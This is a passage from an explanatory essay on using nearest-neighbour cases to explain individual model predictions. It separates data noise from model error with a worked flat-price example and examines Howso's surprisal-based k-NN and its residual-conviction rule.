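# Nearest-neighbour explanations of individual predictions: telling data uncertainty from model uncertainty

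## Predictions, errors and the two kinds of uncertainty

A nearest-neighbour explanation accounts for a model's prediction on one case by presenting the most similar recorded cases. These cases can also help to explain an error. One simple proposed rule compares the model's error on the case with its errors on the similar cases. The rule attributes an error of the usual local size to noise in the data, and treats an unusually large one as a sign that the model may be at fault. Whether this is good advice depends on what "noise" and "the model" mean, and on how much anyone can learn from a single error.

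A model estimates the sale prices of flats from a few recorded features, such as floor area, district and year of construction. It predicts 300 for one flat (all prices are in thousands), and the flat then sells for 340.

Someone who had seen only the 300 might ask why the model gave that figure and not 260 or 350. Methods such as LIME and SHAP try to answer this by giving each feature a share of the prediction, according to how much it raised or lowered the estimate. After the sale, when the estimate turns out to be 40 too low, the question is whether something is wrong with the model or flats like this one sell at a wide range of prices. A breakdown of the 300 by feature cannot answer this, because it would be the same if the flat had sold for exactly 300.

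### Residuals on seen and unseen cases

The residual of a case is the observed value minus the predicted value. For the flat it is 340 − 300 = +40, and the plus sign means the prediction was too low. The absolute residual is the same quantity without its sign.

A residual is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was fitted to that case's outcome. A training residual is the residual on a case in the training data. A leave-one-out residual is found by removing a case, fitting the model to all the others, and then predicting the removed case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, a paper on building reliable error margins, explain why training residuals are typically too small. A flexible model fits the chance variation in its training outcomes along with the underlying pattern (overfitting), and the chance variation in new cases is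 different.

In their simulation, they fitted linear regressions to 100 training cases, raised the number of features step by step from 5 to 200, and built intervals meant to contain 90% of new outcomes. Once there were as many features as cases, the regression reproduced every training outcome exactly, so all the training residuals were zero. Intervals based on those residuals had zero width and contained none of the new outcomes.

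Nearest-neighbour prediction has the same weakness, and one can work it out by hand. The k-nearest-neighbour method predicts the outcome of a case as the average outcome of the k recorded cases most similar to it. A training case is always its own closest match, so with k = 1 the method returns the case's own outcome and the training residual is zero, however well or badly the method predicts new cases. For larger k the residual shrinks less. *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* (Kanagawa, 2024) proves that the leave-one-out residual with k neighbours equals (k + 1)/k times the training residual with k + 1 neighbours, provided that no two cases tie for distance.

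Suppose the predicted 300 is the average price of the four flats most similar to ours. If our flat is also counted as its own fifth neighbour, the average becomes (4 × 300 + 340)/5 = 308 and the residual drops from 40 to 32. Multiplying by 5/4 restores the 40. With only one other neighbour, priced at 300, the average would be 320 and the residual would halve to 20. From here on, we assume that our flat was sold after training, so the +40 is an error on an unseen case.

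### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the standard introduction to the subject, contrast the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both. They can resolve their doubt about the word by checking a dictionary, but studying a fair coin further won't tell them how it will land.

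Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread in outcomes that remains among cases with identical recorded features, like the uncertainty in a coin toss. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the variance of the outcome Y given the recorded features x, Var(Y | x), and counts all other uncertainty as epistemic. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the right prediction rule, and more data or a better model can reduce it. It has at least two sources. The chosen type of model may be unable to express the true relationship, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, and even the right type of model has only a finite sample to learn from.

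A forecast can have a lot of one kind of uncertainty and little of the other. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster who is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50% has a lot of data uncertainty and almost no model uncertainty. A forecaster who puts the chance at 20% but has little data to go on has a good deal of model uncertainty, even though a 20% chance implies less data uncertainty than a 50% chance.

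"Identical recorded features" carries much of the weight in the definition. Two flats can match on area, district and year while one overlooks a park and the other a bypass. If nobody recorded the view, the price difference it makes counts as data uncertainty. To put numbers on this, suppose that flats with exactly our flat's record sell for 310 on average, with a standard deviation of 25 and hence a variance of 625. Half of them have the good view and sell for 330 on average. The other half average 290. Within each half the standard deviation is 15. The variance then splits as Gruber and colleagues show for any omitted feature:

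625 = 225 (variance within each half) + 400 (squared distance of each half's average from 310).

Recording the view would cut the data uncertainty from 25 to 15, even though the flats themselves would be the same. But a model with an extra feature needs more data to fit well, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding features generally lowers data uncertainty and raises model uncertainty. The division between data and model uncertainty, which researchers still debate, therefore only makes sense relative to a given set of features.

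### What the expected squared error consists of

Fix a trained model and write f(x) for its prediction on cases with features x. Write μ(x) for the true mean, the average outcome over all cases with those features. The error on any such case then has two parts:

Y − f(x) = [Y − μ(x)] + [μ(x) − f(x)].

The first bracket is noise, the distance of this outcome from the average for its kind. The second is the gap between the true mean and the prediction. Squaring gives the square of each bracket plus a cross term, 2[Y − μ(x)][μ(x) − f(x)]. Now average over all outcomes that could occur at x. The gap is a constant, and the noise averages to zero because μ(x) is by definition the average of Y. The cross term therefore disappears, and what remains is

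E[(Y − f(x))² | x] = Var(Y | x) + [μ(x) − f(x)]².

The expected squared error of a prediction is the noise variance plus the squared gap between the prediction and the true mean. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) uses this to show that no prediction has a lower expected squared error than the true mean.

For the flat, the true mean is 310 and the prediction is 300, so the squared gap is 100. Adding the noise variance of 625 gives an expected squared error of 725, or a typical error of about 27. A perfect model, which would predict 310, would still typically be off by about 25. Most of the expected squared error on such flats comes from noise, even though the model predicts 10 too low.

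The derivation treats f(x) as a constant, which is correct for an unseen case. For a training case, the prediction depends on that case's outcome, so the gap is not constant and the cross term may not be zero. This is a second reason to use leave-one-out residuals.

A similar split holds for many other ways of scoring predictions. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives the general form, in which expected loss equals a measure of divergence from the truth plus a term that no prediction can remove. Absolute error splits less cleanly. The best prediction is then the median, and the excess over the unavoidable error depends on the shape of the price distribution as well as on the gap between the prediction and the median. Comparing absolute residuals, as the neighbour rule does, is therefore less exact than using the equation above.

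### Why one residual cannot reveal the split

The equation describes an average, and the flat sold once. Its residual of +40 is the sum of two numbers, and only the sum is on record. Every value of the true mean gives a different account of the same sale:

| True mean for such flats | Noise in this sale | Gap between true mean and prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | +40 | 0 | +40 |
| 310 | +30 | +10 | +40 |
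| 330 | +10 | +30 | +40 |
| 340 | 0 | +40 | +40 |
| 360 | −20 | +60 | +40 |

In the first row, the model makes no mistake. In the last row, its mistake is larger than the residual because a low sale price offsets part of it. A residual of zero would be just as ambiguous, because a gap of +20 and noise of −20 cancel.

The 310 row uses the assumption made above, under which three quarters of the error is noise. The 330 row is also correct if the flat has the good view and the view is on record. A model that still predicted 300 would then be 30 too low for flats of this description, and only 10 of the error would be noise. The sale price and the prediction are the same in both rows, but recording the view moves 20 of the 40 from noise to model error.

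Gruber and colleagues, citing a well-known statistics textbook, note that the true mean is unknown outside simulations, so in general one cannot compute the separate terms. Repeated sales would help. If 100 flats with exactly this record had sold, their average price would lie within about 2.5 of the true mean (25 divided by the square root of 100), and their spread would give the noise variance. Subtraction would then give the gap between the prediction and the true mean.

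### Model error is not model uncertainty

The gap of 10 is a model error, a fact about one trained model whether or not anyone knows of it. Model uncertainty is not knowing the size or direction of that gap. The literature often uses one term for both. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021), for instance, uses "epistemic uncertainty" for the actual discrepancy between a trained network and the best possible predictor. It divides this discrepancy into parts due to the type of model, the randomness of the training procedure, and the particular training sample.

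Error can easily occur without uncertainty, and vice versa. An agent who has learned that the model predicts 10 too low in this district faces a model error but no uncertainty about it, and can correct it by adding 10. A model fitted to a handful of sales might hit 310 by luck and so have no error, but anyone relying on it should still be very unsure.

Suppose we retrained the model on many fresh samples of sales, and its predictions for our flat averaged 304 with a standard deviation of 8. The average squared gap from the true mean of 310 would then be (310 − 304)² + 8² = 36 + 64 = 100. Statisticians call the 6 the bias of the method and the 64 its variance. Gruber and colleagues class both as epistemic uncertainty, attributing the variance to limited data and the bias to a wrong type of model. More sales would shrink the variance but might leave the bias unchanged. Retraining would show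 only the scatter of 8, because we would again need the true mean to measure the bias.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) separates the predictive uncertainty a model reports from its performance and from the dispersion in the data. Suppose our model reports 300 with a standard deviation of 15, a variance of 225. Its expected squared error is 725 and the dispersion of actual prices is 625. The paper calls the difference between these two the discrepancy. Here it is the squared gap of 100, and it does not depend on the model's reported variance. The paper concludes that a model's reported uncertainty is not a reliable guide to whether one can trust the model, and that some check against outside evidence is necessary. A single observed sale provides such evidence, but very little of it.

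### Similar cases as approximate repeats

Neighbour methods treat nearly identical flats in a database as approximate repeats of one experiment, since flats do not sell a hundred times with identical records. Chen and Shah write that "things that appear similar are likely similar", and trace the idea to Alhazen's *Book of Optics*. That book, written in the early eleventh century, explains visual recognition by comparison with what the viewer has seen before.

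If the noise in different sales is independent, averaging cancels much of it. With noise of 25 per sale, the average of 25 neighbours has noise of only 5. But the twenty-fifth neighbour is less like our flat than the first, and its true mean may be 320 or 290. Chen and Shah's analysis of the method centres on this trade-off. Using too few neighbours leaves the average noisy, while using too many brings in flats unlike ours. More data reduces the problem because the same number of neighbours then lie closer to our flat.

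The same reasoning applies to errors. The model's residuals on similar flats give an idea of how large its errors usually are in that part of the market, so the 40 can be compared with them. This evidence is only as good as the match, which depends on how similarity is measured and how many comparable sales there are. A large penthouse in a district of small studios still has k nearest neighbours, but none of them is similar enough to count as a repeat observation of it.

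## How a point's neighbours are chosen and used to predict

"Similar" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a distance, a rule that turns two records into a single number that is small for similar cases. Suppose our flat has 70 m² of floor area, stands in the North district and dates from 1990, and that the database contains these six sales:

| Flat | Area (m²) | Year | District | Price |
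|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 1990 | North | 286 |
| B | 69 | 1985 | North | 290 |
| C | 72 | 1995 | North | 320 |
| D | 70 | 1990 | South | 304 |
| E | 66 | 1975 | North | 250 |
| F | 71 | 2015 | North | 380 |

Flat D matches ours in everything except the district, while flat B is in the same district and close in area and year. Which one is nearer depends on how much weight a different district gets relative to a difference of a few square metres and a few years.

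### Distances over mixed features

For numeric features, the usual starting point is the Minkowski distance,

d(x, y) = (Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over the features i and wᵢ is the weight of each. With p = 2 and equal weights this is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. With p = 1 it is the sum of the differences.

Which flat is nearer depends on the units. Using only area and year, with p = 2, flat A is at a distance of 4 from ours and flat F at a distance of 25. If we measure area in square feet, the distances become 43 for A and 27 for F, so F is nearer. The features therefore have to be scaled, and choosing how to scale them means judging which differences matter.

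Districts cannot be subtracted from one another, so the Gower distance gives every feature a contribution between 0 and 1 and averages the contributions. *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) gives a numeric feature's contribution as the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range in the data, and a categorical feature's contribution as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. If areas in the full database run from 20 to 220 m² and years from 1900 to 2020, the distance to flat E is (4/200 + 15/120 + 0)/3 = 0.048. The distance to flat D is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.333.

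Flat D is therefore the farthest of the six, even though it differs from ours only in district. A difference in area would have to span the entire 200 m² range to count as much as a change of district. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) attributes this imbalance to categorical differences always being either the minimum or the maximum possible, whereas numeric differences mostly fall well short of the maximum. A single enormous penthouse in the database would also widen the range and so shrink every other scaled difference in area. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) proposes distances in which the contributions of different features are commensurable (comparable in size), and shows that several common choices of distance and scaling violate this condition.

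### Irrelevant columns and many dimensions

A distance also counts differences unrelated to the outcome. If the database recorded the last digit of each seller's phone number, two otherwise identical flats could be far apart. Most models can learn to ignore such a column, but a plain neighbour search gives it the same weight as the floor area.

Even relevant features make distances less informative when there are many of them. If features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, two random cases differ by 0.33 on average on each feature, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. When these differences are added up over three features, the standard deviation of the total is 41% of its mean. Over 100 features it is 7%, so nearly all cases lie at about the same distance from the one being predicted. Real features overlap in what they record, so it takes more of them to cause this problem,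 but Seppäläinen, Kubečka and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters*, warn that "nearest" can become meaningless with as few as 10 to 15 features if the distance measure is chosen carelessly.

One suggested remedy was to use values of p below 1, which spread the distances out more. Mirkes and Allohibi (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse*, confirmed this, but found that the advantage fades as features are added and that distances bunch together in the same way for every p they tested. They found no statistically significant differences in the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification between p = 2, 1 and 0.5.

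### The Howso method: letting the data set the scale

The neighbour rule for explaining errors comes from a prediction method that researchers at Howso (formerly Diveplane) have revised several times. *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Hazard, Fusting and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method as a way to overcome the known weaknesses of nearest neighbours while keeping every prediction traceable to particular cases. The method has no fixed target, so the same stored data can be used to predict price from area or area from price.

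Its central idea is to scale differences in each feature by how accurately that feature can be predicted from the data. *Surprisal Driven k-NN for Robust and Interpretable Nonparametric Learning* (Banerjee, Hazard and colleagues, 2023), which also proposed residual conviction, calls this inverse residual weighting. The method computes leave-one-out residuals for each feature, averages their absolute values, and divides differences in the feature by that average error. If predictions of area are typically off by 2 m² and predictions of the year by 5, a gap of 4 m² counts as 2 and a gap of 5 years counts as 1. Switching to square feet doesn't affect the result, because the error changes with the units.

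Finding neighbours requires the typical errors, and computing the errors requires neighbours. The method therefore starts from a rough guess at the errors, such as the smallest gap between any two values of a feature, uses it to find neighbours, recomputes the errors from them, and repeats. Both early papers report that the errors largely settle after three or four rounds. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (Hazard, Resnick and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of the method, adds that for some datasets the errors are sensitive to the initial guess, and that the best way to compute them is an open problem.

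The 2025 version also changes what the scale measures. To predict a flat's area, it now searches for flats with a similar year, district and area. It deliberately includes the area itself, even though this makes the error too small, because the authors treat the flat's own area as a stand-in for unrecorded features that would have helped to predict it. They call the resulting typical error the deviation, and interpret it as the difference within which two values count as interchangeable. The deviation is generally smaller than the leave-one-out error of the earlier versions, and the paper uses the ratio between the two to look for missing features. Deviations can vary across the data, since a centimetre is irrelevant to the height of a redwood but may matter for a sapling. Still, the authors find that one value per feature works very well for many datasets.

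### From differences to surprisal

The next step converts each difference into surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of an event's probability. A certain event has a surprisal of zero, and a fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Assume that differences between interchangeable values follow an exponential distribution with the deviation δ as its mean. Hazard and colleagues choose this distribution because it assumes the least when only the mean is known. The probability of a difference larger than d is then e^(−d/δ), and the surprisal is

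−ln e^(−d/δ) = d/δ.

In its simplest form, surprisal is the difference divided by the deviation. Flat A is 4 m² larger than ours, so with a deviation of 2 m² its surprisal is 2 nats. Converting back gives a weight of e^(−2) ≈ 0.14.

The method doesn't use this simple form, however. It replaces the recorded difference with an expected difference, on the grounds that both recorded values are uncertain. If two measurements both read 100, each with a standard error of 10, the true values probably differ. Hazard and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the expected difference is about 11.3 if the errors are normally distributed. The Łukaszyk–Karmowski metric is this kind of average, taken over all the pairs of true values that two records might stand for. Banerjee and colleagues derived a formula for Laplace-distributed errors, which follow two exponential curves placed back to back. With a recorded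 difference d and a mean absolute error b on each value, the expected difference is

d + ½e^(−d/b)(3b + d).

The 2025 method uses the deviation as b. For flat A, with d = 4 and b = 2, the formula gives an expected difference of 4 + ½ × 0.135 × 10 = 4.68 m². Dividing by the deviation gives 2.34 nats. Two identical areas would have an expected difference of 1.5 × 2 = 3 m², or 1.5 nats. The method subtracts this baseline so that identical areas get a difference of zero. This leaves 2.34 − 1.5 = 0.84 nats for flat A, and the weight is e^(−0.84) = 0.43, three times the weight from the simple form.

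The reason for the correction has changed. In the 2019 version, p in the Minkowski distance approaches zero, which turns the distance into a geometric mean of the differences. A geometric mean is unaffected by units, but a single zero difference makes the entire distance zero. A 200 m² flat built in 1990 would have counted as identical to ours because the years match. Using expected differences solved this problem because they are never zero. The current version adds up surprisals and subtracts the baseline, so a match on one feature again adds zero to the distance but no longer cancels the other features.

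The correction now mainly makes the method tolerant of small differences. The method penalises a gap of half a deviation by 0.06 nats, where the simple form would penalise it by 0.5, and a gap of one deviation by 0.24. For large gaps, the correction lowers the penalty by a constant 1.5 nats.

Because of this tolerance, surprisal with constant deviations is not a true distance metric, although the 2025 paper offers a proof that it is. A metric requires that a direct route never be longer than a detour (the triangle inequality). Here the direct distance from 70 m² to 74 m² is 0.84 nats, but the distance through 72 m² is only 0.47 nats (two steps of 0.24, rounded). The proof fails because the inequality it uses to bound the exponential term is reversed. Ranking a single flat's neighbours doesn't depend on the triangle inequality, but some fast search methods use it to skip distant cases, and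 with this measure they could skip a true neighbour.

### From surprisal to a prediction

The surprisal of one case given another is the sum over their features. Categories fit into the sum through estimated probabilities of one category standing in for another. If a flat in the North can stand in for ours with probability 0.8 and a flat in the South with probability 0.2, the mismatch costs ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 nats more than the match. Suppose the deviation is 5 years for the year of construction, and keep 2 m² for the area. The six flats then rank as follows:

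| Flat | Surprisal (nats) | Weight | Gower distance | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.016 | 290 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.017 | 320 |
| A | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.007 | 286 |
| D | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 304 |
| E | 2.49 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 250 |
| F | 3.59 | 0.03 | 0.071 | 380 |

To get the prediction, we multiply each price by its weight, add the results and divide by the total weight. For the first four flats this gives 300, the prediction from our running example, and the unweighted average is also 300. Under the Gower distance, flat E replaces flat D, so the four nearest flats are A, B, C and E, and their average price is 286.5. The sales are the same, so the change of distance alone lowers the prediction by 13.5.

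Adding surprisals is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which treats the features as independent. If the database also recorded the number of rooms, a larger flat's extra size would be counted twice in its total surprisal. To reduce this double counting, the 2025 method multiplies each feature's surprisal by an estimate of how informative that feature is about the target, and it tries to divide this influence among duplicated features. The table above leaves these factors at 1. The weights themselves are best treated as relative, because they would be true probabilities only if differences followed the assumed distributions.

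Relative and absolute weight can differ greatly, as an example in Hazard and colleagues' 2025 paper shows. They predict the species of an iris from four measurements of its flower. The closest recorded flower has a petal 1.2 cm longer, a difference of about 17 deviations. The surprisals of the four features add up to about 25 nats, but each is multiplied by an influence factor of roughly a quarter, which reduces the total to 6.37, so this best match has a weight of only 0.0017. Twelve flowers contribute to the prediction. After their weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the best match has 26% of the total and the species versicolor has 96%. The prediction therefore looks almost certain even though no flower in the data is a close match. Anyone who uses neighbours to explain a case should look at the weights before rescaling as well as after.

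### How many neighbours to use

In the example, the unweighted prediction is 290 with one neighbour, 305 with two, 300 with four and 305 with all six. Weighting makes the choice of k matter less. The weighted average of all six is 299, because E and F together have only 5% of the weight.

The classic way to choose k is to try every value and keep the one with the lowest average squared leave-one-out residual. Azadkia (2019), in *Optimal Choice of k for k-Nearest Neighbor Regression*, shows why this works without knowing the true means. As with a single prediction, the expected value of this average is the noise variance plus the mean squared gap between the predictions and the true means. The noise variance is the same for every k, so the k with the smallest expected average also has the smallest mean squared gap.

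With a finite sample, the chosen k may be slightly wrong by chance. Azadkia proves that the resulting increase in mean squared error over the best possible k shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n) for n cases, whether the true relationship is smooth or jagged. The theorem assumes that the noise has the same distribution everywhere and rarely takes extreme values. The shortcut that Kanagawa proved makes the leave-one-out residuals quick to compute.

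A single k for the whole dataset is still a compromise, because a studio among hundreds of near-identical ones may have 50 good matches, while an unusual house may have only three. The standard Howso method therefore adds cases one at a time, in order of surprisal, and stops when the next case would add less than a threshold probability, by default 1/e³, or about 0.05. The formula can be read in more than one way. If it refers to the next case's share of the total weight, flat D passes with 12% and flat E fails with 4%, so our neighbourhood is the first four flats. The iris example must use another reading or setting, because its twelfth flower has a share of only 1.3%.

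It isn't clear that the flexible neighbourhood predicts better. The 2025 paper offers a second version, for users who want to predict only one feature, that goes back to one k for the entire dataset, chosen from the Fibonacci numbers between 3 and 144. This version also tries several values of p for combining the surprisals, and tries equal feature weights as well as the estimated ones. It scores better on classification, but because it makes all these changes together, we can't tell from the comparison how much the choice of k contributed.

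### How accurate the predictions are

A distance that selects poor comparisons will harm both the predictions and any explanation based on the neighbours, so predictive accuracy is a useful check on the distance. The 2025 paper compares both versions with XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used programs that combine many decision trees, on 145 classification and 258 regression datasets from a public benchmark collection. The table gives mean scores, and higher is better for every measure. The Matthews correlation measures agreement between predicted and true classes, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The Spearman correlation measures how well the predictions rank the outcomes, and R² is the share of the variance in outcomes that the predictions account for.

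| Mean score | Howso, any feature | Howso, one target | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: accuracy | 0.807 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.825 |
| Classification: Matthews correlation | 0.599 | 0.650 | 0.659 | 0.651 |
| Regression: Spearman correlation | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.919 | 0.916 |
| Regression: R² | 0.848 | 0.834 | 0.808 | 0.787 |

The single-target version is roughly level with the tree methods on classification and slightly ahead on regression. The general version falls behind on classification. Most of the gaps are small, and Howso's researchers were testing their own product. The larger gaps in R² may be misleading, because a few datasets on which a method fails badly can drag down its mean. The results suggest that a neighbour method can compete with strong standard tools on tabular data, despite the much poorer reputation of plain nearest neighbours.

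The improvement over plain nearest neighbours is clearer in the 2023 paper, which compared them with the then-current version of the method on 308 datasets. That version had a mean R² of 0.857 and a mean Matthews correlation of 0.645, compared with 0.725 and 0.563 for plain nearest neighbours. Both methods average similar cases, so most of the gain presumably comes from a better measure of similarity and better weights.

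### Learning the distance

Inverse residual weighting scales a feature by how predictable it is, which is not the same as how much it matters for the price. Another approach is to learn the distance from the outcomes. Seppäläinen and colleagues did this for clusters of molecules in the atmosphere, whose binding energies are slow to calculate exactly but fast to predict from similar clusters. They described each cluster by a long list of numbers and used metric learning for kernel regression, which adjusts the distance step by step to reduce the squared leave-one-out error, so that clusters with similar energies end up close together. The learned distance can stretch some directions and shrink others, including directions that combine several features.

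On a standard set of small organic molecules, with 25,000 training cases, neighbours under the learned distance had a mean absolute error of about 3 kcal/mol, compared with 9.6 under the Euclidean distance. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method in the field that weighs all the training cases, was more accurate still, with an error of about 1 kcal/mol from only 10,000 cases. But on clusters of sulphuric acid and water, with only 5,000 training cases, it needed 100 times the computing time of the slowest neighbour method.

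The learned distance also made k easier to choose. On the acid and water clusters, any value from 5 to 15 worked about equally well, while the Euclidean version was more sensitive to k. A distance built from the similarity measure that kernel ridge regression uses successfully did little better than the Euclidean distance, so a measure that works well inside one model may still pick poor neighbours.

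For ordinary tables of data, *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (2024) combines an older method for learning a distance with modern deep learning. The resulting model, ModernNCA, often outperforms both tree-based and deep learning models on classification and regression. Chen and Shah show that decision trees and the large ensembles built from them are also weighted neighbour methods with a learned distance. Roughly speaking, two flats are close if the trees often sort them into the same groups. Someone who wants to explain an ensemble's prediction can therefore use the distance the ensemble has learned.

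Nearest neighbours can also be used with neural networks. A network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) searches at every layer for the training cases whose representations are nearest to the test input's. If these neighbours mostly belong to a class other than the predicted one, the training data give the prediction little support. In the paper's experiments, this measure of support accurately identified inputs unlike anything the network had learned to handle, and the neighbours helped to explain the network's failures.

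Neighbours of this kind are similar in the network's representation. If a network that prices flats had learned to ignore the year of construction, a flat from 1900 could be right next to ours in that representation, while a search that used the recorded features would place it far away.

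## Comparing one residual with the neighbours' residuals

Residual conviction, which Banerjee and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the average size of the model's errors on the neighbours divided by the size of its error on the case itself, here our flat.

### The 2023 definition and the rule

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the k recorded cases nearest to the case in question.
2. Compute a leave-one-out residual for each of them.
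3. Average the absolute values of these residuals. This average is the local residual.
4. Divide the local residual by the absolute residual of the case itself.

As a formula, with yᵢ for the outcome of neighbour i and f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) for the prediction made without it,

residual conviction = [(1/k) Σ |yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|] / |y − f(x)|.

The published equation doesn't specify leave-one-out residuals, but the paper uses them to set the scale of each feature, and the ratio makes little sense without them. Training residuals are typically too small, so ordinary errors on new flats would look unusually large by comparison.

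Banerjee and colleagues write that if a decision is incorrect but its residual conviction is close to 1, the uncertainty is "likely due to uncertainty in the data rather than the model". Their reasoning is presumably that if the model makes errors of this size on all similar cases, outcomes in that part of the data are hard to predict. They don't state the converse, that a low residual conviction suggests the uncertainty comes from the model. They say only that a prediction becomes less certain as residual conviction approaches 0. But a rule that could only attribute uncertainty to the data would be of little use for finding faults in the model, so it is natural to infer the converse.

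Two hypothetical versions of the local market, one erratic and one steady, illustrate the rule. In both, our flat has five neighbours (not the six flats used earlier), and the model predicted 300 for it, but it sold for 340.

| Market | Neighbours' residuals | Local residual | Our flat's absolute residual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | +35, −42, +38, −45, +40 | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Steady | +4, −5, +3, −6, +2 | 4 | 40 | 0.1 |

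In the erratic market, the model misses by 35 to 45 on every neighbour, so an error of 40 is normal. Under the rule, that error probably comes from the data. Prices there may depend on the view, which nobody recorded, or on how many bidders turn up. In the steady market, the model comes within 6 of the price on every neighbour, but its error on our flat is ten times as large as usual. Here the rule implies that the model is the likely source of the error. It may mishandle something about our flat that the neighbours don't share.

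The average ignores the signs of the residuals, so five errors that all had a plus sign would give the same ratio.

Anyone can compute the local residual before the sale, because it depends only on flats that have already sold. It gives a rough forecast of the error, about 40 in the erratic market and about 4 in the steady one. The ratio can be computed only after the sale, because the sale price appears in its denominator. Banerjee and colleagues describe the ratio as showing how uncertain a prediction is relative to how uncertain one would expect it to be. That description is a little misleading, since the ratio contains the actual error, so a buyer who relied on the 300 could not have used it as a warning.

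### How low is a low ratio?

Banerjee and colleagues give no cut-off for residual conviction, but one of their assumptions provides a rough guide. They assume that absolute residuals follow an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones increasingly rare. If we knew the mean error exactly, the chance of a ratio of t or lower would be e^(−1/t). In practice we have to estimate the mean from k neighbours. If their errors and our own are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, the chance becomes

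(1 + 1/(kt))^(−k).

| Ratio at or below | Mean error known exactly | 30 neighbours | 5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 14% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

A ratio of 0.5 is therefore unremarkable, since roughly one case in five or six would have a ratio that low even if nothing distinguished it from its neighbours. A ratio of 0.1 is much rarer, but its rarity depends on the number of neighbours. It would occur by chance about once in 22,000 cases if the mean were known exactly, but once in 243 with five neighbours, because all five may have small errors by luck. Using five neighbours, a firm that valued 10,000 flats would find about 40 such cases even if its model treated all of them equally well. Real errors often include more extreme values than an exponential distribution would produce, which would raise the number further.

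### Wrong categories

The rule refers to an incorrect "decision", a word that suits categories better than prices. Suppose a model predicts whether a flat will sell within a month. The simplest residual is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which matches the paper's suggested distance of 1 between unequal categories. For a wrong answer, the ratio is then the share of neighbours that the model also got wrong.

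This makes "close to 1" a strange standard. Suppose that 30% of flats like ours fail to sell within a month, for reasons the recorded features don't capture. The best possible model predicts a quick sale for all of these flats, so it is wrong on about 30% of the neighbours. Each wrong prediction then gets a ratio of about 0.3, even though noise caused all of them. The ratio would be near 1 only if the model were wrong on nearly all the neighbours, which noise alone would hardly ever cause in a good model.

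In their 2025 paper, Hazard and colleagues use a better residual for categories, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true category. If a model correctly puts the chance of a quick sale at 70%, its residual is 0.7 when the flat fails to sell quickly and 0.3 when it does sell quickly. Its average residual on such flats is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the ratio for a wrong answer is 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. That is closer to 1 but still well below it, even though the error is pure noise. The rule suits numeric predictions better, where errors can be any size.

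### The 2019 forerunner

Hazard and colleagues defined the general notion of conviction in 2019, before the residual version existed, as the expected surprisal divided by the observed surprisal. A value of 1 means "as surprising as expected", and 0.5 means "twice as surprising". Residual conviction fits this definition if absolute residuals follow an exponential distribution. The surprisal of an error is then the error divided by the mean error, and its expected value is 1. Dividing 1 by the observed surprisal gives the local residual divided by the case's own residual.

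The 2019 paper has no measure by that name. Its nearest equivalent is prediction conviction, which divides a case's typical distance to its nearest neighbours by the typical size of the residuals and compares the result with the average over the dataset. A low value means that the case is unusually far from its neighbours, given the surrounding uncertainty. Prediction conviction doesn't compare the error on a case with the errors on its neighbours.

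Hazard and colleagues did, however, suggest using prediction conviction together with the residuals, which anticipates the later rule. When residuals are wide, they warn that the prediction may be unreliable if prediction conviction is high, and suggest that more training data of the same kind might improve it if conviction is low. In the erratic market, we would check whether our flat has plenty of close matches. If it does, more sales would probably not help much. If even the nearest matches are not very similar to it, the wide residuals may reflect a shortage of comparable flats.

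This earlier suggestion is arguably closer to the usual meaning of model uncertainty, because it is based on whether there is enough evidence near the case rather than on whether the error has the typical size, as in the 2023 rule.

### The 2025 version: allowing for the deviation

In their 2025 paper, Hazard and colleagues keep the ratio but adjust both parts of it for the deviation, the difference within which two values count as interchangeable. They replace each residual d with the expected difference from the previous section, d + ½e^(−d/δ)(3δ + d), where δ is the deviation. Suppose that the deviation for prices is 3. In the steady market, the two parts become

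local residual: 4 + ½e^(−4/3)(9 + 4) = 5.71

our flat's residual: 40 + ½e^(−40/3)(9 + 40) = 40.00

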